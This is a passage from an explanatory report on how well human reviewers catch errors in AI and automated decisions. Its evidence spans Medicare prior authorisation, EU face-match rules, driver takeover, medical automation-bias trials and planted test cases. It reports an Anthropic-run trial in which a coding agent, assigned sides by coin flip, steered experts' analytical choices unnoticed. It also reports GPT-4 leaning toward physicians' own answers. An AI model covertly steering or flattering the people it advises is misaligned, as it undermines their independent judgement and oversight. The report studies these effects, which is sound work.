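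In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the notice launching WISeR transferred decision-making authority to the companies and that CMS should have sent the notice to Congress before it took effect. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. CMS plans to run WISeR until the end of 2031, and WISeR continues under a stopgap spending law that expires on December 11, 2026.

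#### When a wrong approval also does harm

WISeR exists because approving everything caused problems too. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, and the health department's inspector general warned of fraud, according to KFF Health News. An advisory commission had flagged kyphoplasty, a surgery for spinal fractures, as overused. Medicare can recover its payment for an unnecessary operation, but it can't reverse any injury to the patient.

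Wrong approvals are also harder to find, because a patient who can't get an injection will complain but a supplier paid for unnecessary skin substitutes won't. Suppliers can also learn which phrases in a medical record produce an instant approval. The head of Humata Health, the company reviewing requests in Oklahoma, says its software gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. The figure doesn't include requests that were approved without such support. An operator with an approve-only rule therefore needs random checks of its approvals, and mandatory review for services or suppliers with a record of abuse.

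In some work, approvals rather than refusals should require a person. Software that inspects welds could reject a part without human review, since a second inspection is cheap, but only a qualified inspector could release a part for use in a pressure vessel. For drug orders, approval and refusal can both do serious harm, so a pharmacist may need to confirm some of each.

### Two people to confirm a face match

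Remote biometric identification identifies people at a distance by comparing, for example, faces on a camera with a database. The main danger is a false match, which can lead to an innocent person's arrest. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14(5) will forbid operators to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate.

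Suppose a camera scans 50,000 passers-by, of whom five are on a watchlist. The system flags four of the five but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, which is about 50 people. Only 4 of the 54 alerts, or 7%, are right. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches, five innocent people remain under suspicion. A second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce that to 0.5 on average, if the two make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, all five remain. Even reviewers who never speak to each other may both mistake the same lookalike for someone on the watchlist.

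The extra check also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer confirms 90% of them, the pair will confirm 81%. Under the Act's recital 73, one of the two people may be the person operating the system, and automatic logs of their separate checks could be sufficient. But an auditor could not tell from two log entries alone whether the second person had seen the first person's answer.

The two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove much of the protection, since a wrong match in these areas is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

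### When nobody responds in time

Handing a case to a reviewer takes time, so the operator must decide in advance what the system does while it waits. The operator must also set a safe default in case no reviewer answers before the deadline. The right default depends on the harm that waiting does.

| Case | While the system waits | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal of housing support | Existing payments continue | A manager gets the file, and payments continue |
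| New drug order at ten times the usual dose | The pharmacy holds the order | The on-call pharmacist contacts the prescriber, and the hold stays in place |
| Repeat order for a long-used epilepsy drug | The patient uses the remaining supply | A pharmacist authorises a few days' supply |
| Car at motorway speed | The car keeps driving and warns the driver | The car slows down and stops |

A benefits claim can safely wait only if the applicant has something to live on, so a new applicant with no income may need a provisional payment. The two drug orders need different defaults. If a hospital put every unanswered order on hold, it would protect the first patient from a potentially fatal overdose, but the second could miss doses and have a fatal seizure.

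An insurer can also let requests through when its review process isn't working. About a month before WISeR began, Innovaccer, which handled Ohio's requests, told CMS that its software was not fully ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. According to the records EFF released, Innovaccer called this "the only path available". The plan favoured patients over fraud control. That was defensible for a short period, but it gave up the purpose of the trial. It also didn't prevent delays. In March, Ohio practices still complained of weeks-long waits, and one reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that Medicare issues with each request.

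A moving car cannot be held until a person decides, as a case file can. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away from the road, but must take control when the car issues a takeover request. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when using a handheld device.

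The average takeover time is a poor guide for design because some drivers take far longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people in a simulator at 113 km/h in non-urgent situations. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for those doing one. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds, during which the car would have travelled 800 metres. These times show only when drivers took control, and someone who has just looked up from a phone may take the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

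UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a fallback for when the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" at least 10 seconds after the request, or sooner if there is a severe failure. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 113 km/h, braking at that rate takes about eight seconds and 120 metres. This is safer than leaving the car uncontrolled, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is still a hazard. Where a vehicle can change lanes safely without the driver, stopping on the hard shoulder is a better default.

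## How often people catch a wrong recommendation

In the threshold calculation, the number of wrong decisions doubled when hypothetical reviewers saw the recommendation first and caught only 40% of the system's errors. Experiments, mostly in medicine, have found that real reviewers catch about 20% to 65% of wrong recommendations. The rate seems to depend at least as much on the kind of recommendation as on the kind of reviewer.

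### Following wrong advice, overruling right advice

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. Automation bias, or undue deference to the system, is one reason reviewers miss some. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. A reviewer may also miss an error because the case is hard and she would have made the same error on her own.

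To separate the two causes, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and measures how often people switch when the AI is right and when it is wrong. For experiments that recorded no first answer, it estimates the initial disagreement from a control group that worked without AI.

Reviewers can also overrule a recommendation that was right. Suppose the office tests a reviewer on 200 files with known answers, and the system is wrong on 40 of them. She corrects 24 of the 40, a catch rate of 60%, and wrongly overturns 8 of the 160 right recommendations, or 5%. That leaves 176 correct decisions, compared with 160 for the system alone. But if the system were wrong on only 1 file in 200, her review at the same rates would add more errors than it removed. Over 10,000 files, she would correct 30 of the system's 50 errors and introduce about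 500 of her own.

Review improves accuracy only if

k × e > s × (1 − e)

where e is the system's error rate, k the catch rate and s the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overturns. With a k of 60% and an s of 5%, the system has to be wrong in more than 7.7% of files before her review helps. A careful reviewer of a very accurate system will therefore overrule it rarely, but so will a careless one, and an operator that only counts overrides can't tell them apart.

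### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If the system makes one error in every 200 files, a reviewer who reads 40 files a day is given one wrong recommendation a week on average. If she catches 40% of them, she finds one every two and a half weeks. She agrees with the system in nearly all her other checks, so she learns to expect to agree.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured a similar effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

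Even a reviewer whose attention never slipped would have trouble catching rare errors. Suppose she works out each answer independently and is wrong in 3% of files, while the system is wrong in 0.5%. Over 10,000 files they will disagree about 350 times, and the system will be wrong in only about 50 of those cases. If she has only her own reading to go on, she should accept the system's answer every time, which means she catches no errors. If the system were wrong in 10% of files, she would be right in 78% of the disagreements and should usually keep her own answer. As a system improves, a reviewer's disagreement therefore becomes weaker evidence of an error, and she needs a fact that settles the question, such as the employer's explanation of a holiday payment.

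Few experiments reproduce these conditions, because researchers need enough errors to measure how often people catch them. In the medical trials that follow, between 10% and 100% of the recommendations in a batch were wrong. A hospital with a more reliable system can't assume that its staff would catch the same share of errors.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. More than a third of the participants were students. Each participant received recommendations from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations to control how many were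 wrong.

The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign of a serious malfunction. Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and gave an answer before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer.

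In the first block, the physicians' final answers were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the system. They must have rejected about 10% to 21% of its right recommendations. The low figure assumes they never caught the system's one error, and the high figure assumes they always did. In the other three blocks, they did better than the system but worse than physicians without advice, judging by the first answers of the half who listened first.

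In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, the physicians caught 58% of the errors. Guessing would have caught 50%. Those who saw the advice first caught 65%. Those who answered before seeing it caught 52%, although the researchers had expected them to do better. Their first answers were about as accurate as in earlier blocks, so the advice led some of them to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

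Confidence may help explain this. In the group that answered first, the physicians' confidence in their own unaided answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the system did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement before the system's. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

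A hospital's system would probably not deteriorate so sharply within 40 cases, and a slower decline could be easier or harder to notice. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched images make it impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the wrong advice alone. The physicians also could not examine a patient or order further tests, which might have resolved many of the doubtful cases in a clinic.

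### Trials with wrong medical advice

A language model gives reasons along with its answer, and a false reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

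For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. One case was a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which nerve signals fail to reach the muscles properly. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells, and cited an electrical muscle test that appeared nowhere in the case (Bihorac, 2026, *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*).

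The physicians who received flawed advice in three of their six cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If they did as well on those cases as the other physicians, their first choice was right in about 62% of the flawed ones. The trial had no group without AI or without the course, so it can't show how the physicians would have done alone or how much the training helped. GPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors.

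*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured how well clinicians performed without AI help. The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and showed them real cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, separately or together. For each cause, clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment. An AI model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100.

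The researchers classed some predictions as potentially harmful, and about nine in ten of these were wrong. On these cases, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. Most of the errors they made with AI would have happened anyway because the cases were hard. The advice added 12 percentage points to the error rate, increasing both unnecessary treatments and missed ones. An operator whose reviewers catch only half of wrong recommendations should therefore check how they do on the same files without advice, since discouraging automation bias will not help much if they can't find the right answer themselves.

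In a 2023 trial led by the same researcher, 457 clinicians saw systematically biased predictions, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points to 61.7%. Showing them what the model had based its prediction on raised their accuracy to 63.9%, but AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes this improvement as not statistically significant.

Experience helps people catch wrong recommendations, but less than an employer might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

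| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups were about equally accurate with good advice, so the office could not have used its ordinary results to pick out the people who would resist bad advice. In an older study of 50 mammogram readers that The Transmitter describes, the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Practice with a faulty system may also teach people less than one would expect. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

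### When people reject good advice

In a 2024 trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that clinicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that fit their existing beliefs. Some of the gap may instead come from how the physicians questioned the model. A later trial of GPT-4, cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a modest improvement.

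People may also tire of advice, including good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) measured how often experts accepted helpful AI advice after first answering a question wrongly. Among experts who received advice on every question, acceptance fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later. The sample was small, with 182 wrong answers across all the experts in the study, but the result suggests that long exposure doesn't always make people more compliant. The arbitrators in the London mammogram study also rejected good advice when they dismissed cancers that the software had correctly marked.

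*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), the best-known attempt to add up both kinds of error, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. That shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call small. Combinations fell short in decision tasks and did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. They also tended to beat the person alone when the person was the stronger partner, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

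Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, adding a person to a decision will now reduce accuracy more often than it did then. This fits the first block of the heart-sound study, where physicians lowered the accuracy of a system from 90% to 81%. Sweden's MASAI trial is an important reason not to be pessimistic about all combinations of people and AI, but it compared radiologists who used AI with other radiologists, not with the software alone.

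### Recommendations with no right answer

Many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer, so nobody can calculate a catch rate for them. Researchers can still measure how often people adopt whichever answer the AI favors. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports such a trial, run for the AI company Anthropic with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences.

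Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, estimating the effect of an advisory programme on the farms in a fictional cooperative. They had to make four analytical decisions and then recommend expanding the programme or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the decisions, which included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production. For each decision, a coin flip that the participants did not know about set which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to give way if the data clearly supported the other option.

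In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even when they had already taken a position, they switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. In 39% of all decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been due to chance (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). But the four coin flips for the earlier decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So a reviewer who is free to accept or reject the last step may be choosing between outcomes that the machine's earlier steps have largely settled. The prediction analysis was exploratory, and the researchers registered their plan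 only after the first 17 participants had begun.

The participants' accounts gave little sign of this. In their justifications, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If an office asks reviewers to write a reason for each decision, a well-written reason therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer thought independently.

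The agent was told to take sides, so this was a test of deliberate persuasion. The participants knew the method but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agent with no assigned side was hardly neutral either, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs. The 86% does not count as automation bias in the strict sense, because following the agent was never wrong.

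### What happens in working offices

Few published figures show how long staff spend on a case. One comes from *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica (2023). Cigna, a US health insurer, used software that compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company would pay for. Company doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the software was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment and did not use AI.

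The documents don't show how many of those rejections were wrong. But nobody can open a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor could catch only errors that were obvious on the screen. The earlier example of an overloaded benefits office allowed three minutes per refusal, which is 150 times as long.

Override rates are easier to find than review times, but they are harder to interpret because a low rate can result from either a good algorithm or weak review. *Automating Society* (AlgorithmWatch, 2019) reports that staff at Poland's employment service changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the categories an algorithm assigned to job seekers. Given the staff's workload and the managers who discouraged changes, this probably reflects weak review more than a good algorithm.

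*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied a security operations centre, an office that investigates possible computer attacks, where an AI assistant drafted the analysis of each alert. Analysts kept the assistant's recommendation in 74 tickets (69%) and deleted it in the rest. Even in a record this detailed, a deletion does not necessarily mean that an analyst caught an error. Analysts who deleted the recommendation still reused a median of 94.2% of the draft, against 97.2% for those who kept it, and in two cases they deleted it because someone had already taken the recommended action. The assistant made no recommendation when it judged an alert harmless, so these figures would not include a real attack that it had dismissed.

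Other field studies find reviewers much less passive than laboratory studies do. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, only 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in hospital pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, staff used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them.

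*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, but it did little better than chance. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. If the specialists had been copying the chatbot, these comparisons should have shown some sign of it.

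None of these three studies compared what doctors corrected with a full list of the errors, so their catch rate is unknown. A doctor who corrects notes every day may still miss a wrong dose. But unlike most laboratory subjects, the doctors had been in the room with the patient or knew the patient's history, so they could compare the machine's text with what they knew.

### The child-welfare hotline

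The clearest evidence that staff can resist a faulty system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since 2016, a statistical tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's history in public records. For some time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and show wrong scores, which created an unplanned experiment.

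In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated what the scores should have been. The tool influenced workers' decisions after it was introduced, but workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. This was true even for the highest scores, where the default was to investigate and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to.

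The physicians in the heart-sound study had a recording and a recommendation about the same recording. Hotline workers, by contrast, had the caller's account of what had happened that day, which the score did not use. They could also check the county's records to see whether a family had the history that a high score implied. An error in the tool's inputs did not affect the caller's account, so the account and the score could conflict. The workers had done the job before the tool existed and knew what a serious case looked like without it. The tool gave them only a number, with no fluent argument for it.

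They also had the authority to disagree, though with some effort. Some of the Polish advisers had it only on paper.

The study compared the displayed score with a corrected score, which is still only an estimate of risk, so overriding a wrong score was not necessarily a good decision for the child. The study also covers only one county and one fault, which limits what it shows about catch rates. Scores far from what the caller describes are easier to doubt than scores that are slightly off, so a fault that shifted every score by a point might have gone unnoticed for years.

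### Checkable and uncheckable recommendations

A recommendation is checkable if the reviewer has time to find evidence that would look different if the recommendation were wrong. The cleaner's refusal was checkable because the employer knew what the extra 250 euros was for. That evidence was independent of the tax record that caused the software's error, and it was strong enough to outweigh even a very good record of past accuracy. A faint heart murmur is also independent evidence, but weaker. If the reviewer hears one and the machine reports nothing, she still doesn't know which of them is wrong.

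*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. This fits the poor results for mammogram categories, where choosing between two grades of suspicion is a matter of judgement. It may also explain part of the difference between trials and clinics, since reviewers given a written case can't get any information beyond it.

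Some parts of a recommendation can be easier to check than others. In the Pakistani trial, physicians could have checked the supposed muscle test by looking for it in the case, but choosing between two nerve and muscle diseases took expertise. Nobody could check the hotline score on the day of the call, because it was a forecast, but workers could check the history behind it. In the Anthropic trial, no fact would have shown either option to be wrong, so a second opinion could reveal a disagreement but not an error.

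An omission, such as a missing allergy, is hard to catch because the summary contains no statement to check against the record. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* finds that missing information is the main problem with AI summaries of patient notes and is harder to detect than invented information. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* cites a study of 100 emergency department notes in which GPT-4's summaries left out clinically relevant information in 47% of cases. Newer models may omit less, but the only sure way to find an omission is to read the whole record, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save.

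Reviewers can miss even errors that are easy to check. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, human readers found between 33% and 69% of the factual errors in reports of head scans, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, found 89%. Reviewers can catch only the errors they are able to check, and their attention and working conditions determine how many of those they catch. A reviewer with a telephone and time to use it could check the holiday payment, but her colleague with three minutes and no access to the payslips could not.

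## Ways to make human review work better

The simplest way to stop a reviewer from following a doubtful recommendation is to hide it. Threshold schemes do this when they defer a case without a recommendation. Their calculations assume that the reviewer then decides as well as she would without software. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption on the 259 clinicians who had treated patients with breathing failure.

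### Withholding doubtful recommendations

Each clinician decided on treatment for nine patients, the first three without AI and the next six with it. In three of the six AI cases, the model had made at least one potentially harmful prediction. One group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each potentially harmful prediction, along with all the other predictions. For example, a clinician might see scores for pneumonia and heart failure, but only the message for chronic lung disease. Clinicians in this group first had to confirm they understood that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

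| On the potentially harmful predictions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as those who saw the predictions. For every 1,000 treatments that patients needed, they would miss about 420, compared with 310 without AI. In this illness, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one. The difference in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

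Some clinicians may have read a deferral as a "no" despite the instructions. The predictions that stayed on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

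Anyone testing a threshold scheme should therefore show reviewers the exact message they will see at work. The benefits office should also count wrong refusals and wrong grants separately, because a total error rate could hide a shift towards refusal.

The office would also withhold more good advice than Jabbour and colleagues did in their experiment. They used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. The office would have to decide from the confidence score alone. In its lowest two bands, the system is right in 1,640 of 2,000 files, so 82% of the hidden recommendations would be right.

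Hiding all of the AI's output on a doubtful case may be safer than hiding part of it. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation experiment in which people saw either all of the output or none, and withholding it did reduce the harm from inaccurate predictions.

### Judging first and seeing the advice afterwards

An operator can also show reviewers every recommendation, but only after they have recorded their own answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this as protection against anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. The operator can also compare reviewers' first and final answers to learn how accurate they are without advice and how often the advice misleads them.

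The evidence that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice improves decisions is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, methods that interrupt automatic acceptance, including judging first, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a 373-participant experiment in which three such methods failed in assessments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the heart-sound study, physicians who answered first caught fewer errors than those who saw the advice first.

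Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared seeing an AI's analysis before answering with seeing it afterwards, in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who answered first scored 75% on diagnostic cases on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and the difference between 82% and 85% could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions. The AI alone scored close to 90%, far above the physicians' unaided score, so the trial mainly shows how people use good advice and provides little evidence about how they catch errors.

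Physicians in the trial's answer-first group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The transcripts suggested that the AI unexpectedly leaned towards those answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. An operator can avoid this by giving the AI only the case.

People may keep their first answer because they feel sure of it, whether or not it is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. Having to judge before seeing the AI's answer can also annoy people. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the methods that worked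 best against overreliance frustrating or cumbersome.

*Beyond AI advice* proposes hiding the AI's answer from the reviewer. The person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers simulated this by recombining over 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer and deepfake detection. In all ten, accuracy was higher than when people saw the AI's advice before deciding, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The least accurate third of people gained most. The person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, and the paper suggests saving the best experts for these.

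Suppose the benefits office used this method for the 2,000 files in its lowest two bands, where the system is right 82% of the time and reviewers 97%. If all errors were independent, about 400 files would need a second reviewer as a tiebreaker, costing 8,000 euros, and wrong decisions would fall from 60 to 23. But cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. In the ten datasets, the tiebreaker rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. If the office's tiebreakers rejected only half of the wrong AI answers, wrong decisions would rise to 187, and the office would do better to let the first reviewer decide. It should measure how accurate its tiebreakers are on disputed files before adopting the method.

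### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation can help a reviewer if it makes a recommendation easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. In the cleaner's case, the explanation "income above the limit" would add nothing, but "1,150 euros, including 250 euros paid once in March" would point the reviewer to the mistake.

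Explanations that are easy to understand but limited can make decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Mitchell and colleagues add that people seldom study every detail of an explanation, and that the explanation may be wrong. Even good explanations may not help experts much. In the skin cancer data that *Beyond AI advice* analysed, dermatologists did no better when the advice came with an explanation.

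Making reviewers do something with the explanation may work better. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a diabetes-prediction study in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance on the AI and made decisions more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers, at high-stakes moments, what evidence would change their mind. Such questions take time to answer, and reviewers may start pasting in stock responses, so an office should keep the questions for its most serious decisions.

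*First Impressions* also cites an experiment on housing estimates in which showing the model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it. The EDPS wants systems to display confidence scores for this reason. But a displayed score helps only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores. If the system gives the cleaner's refusal a score of 0.98, showing it will make the reviewer less likely to ring the employer.

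### Access to evidence the system did not use

Reviewers need information from outside the system to find errors in what it read. The EDPS lists access to relevant information among the conditions for effective oversight, along with a way to intervene, the authority to do so and the right intentions. In the benefits office, this means letting reviewers open the payslips and call employers.

However, giving reviewers access to information the model lacks is not enough on its own. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could read each patient's medical history, current medicines and examination findings, none of which the model had used. They still did worse when they saw the model's wrong predictions.

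Gathering more evidence also takes time, so it is most worthwhile where errors are common. Suppose a telephone call costs 10 euros and raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 40% to 60%. In the lowest two bands, where 18% of recommendations are wrong and an error costs 1,000 euros, each call prevents 36 euros of harm on average. In the second-highest band, where 3% are wrong, it prevents only 6 euros, which is less than the call costs. Reviewers should still call if something in such a file looks odd.

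### Planted test cases

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which reviewer and system reach the same answer, is as hard to interpret as the override rate. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. An operator can test whether reviewers are checking the system's recommendations by planting some it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers correct.

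Airport baggage screening already uses Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners must respond to each threat as if it were real, and the software immediately reports whether they caught it. The EDPS values this mainly because it keeps screeners alert in a job where real threats are rare, and because the results can guide training. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for AI systems, where a reviewer who missed an error would take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

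Suppose the benefits office plants 50 wrong recommendations and its reviewers catch 40. The estimated catch rate is 40/50, or 80%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.8 and n at 50, this gives 69% to 91%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 67% to 89%. The system makes 360 errors a month in the lowest two bands. If reviewers catch 80% of them, they miss 72, but the true figure could plausibly be from 40 to 119. If the office catches 200 of 250 planted errors over five months, the interval narrows to between 75% and 84%.

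Ten planted errors are too few to judge an individual reviewer. A reviewer who catches 8 of them has a detection rate with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%, so she may be no better than a colleague who catches 6. The test also measures only missed errors. To find out how often reviewers overturn good advice, the office needs a second set of files with recommendations it knows are right.

The result is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the system's real ones. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted errors are wrong sums, of which reviewers catch 38, and 10 are misread one-off payments, of which they catch 2. The overall catch rate is 80%. But if the system's real errors are half wrong sums and half misread payments, reviewers catch only about 58% of them. The office should therefore report the catch rate for each type separately and weight the rates by how often each type occurs in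 its audits.

Past mistakes make better test cases than invented ones, although they are biased too. An auditor or applicant has already noticed them, so they may be easier to spot than mistakes nobody has found. Benefits files are also harder to test with than X-ray images. A screener can identify a weapon from the image alone, but a benefits reviewer may need to ring an employer, and an invented employer won't answer. Unless a member of staff plays the employer, the reviewers who check most thoroughly will either realise they are being tested or be underrated.

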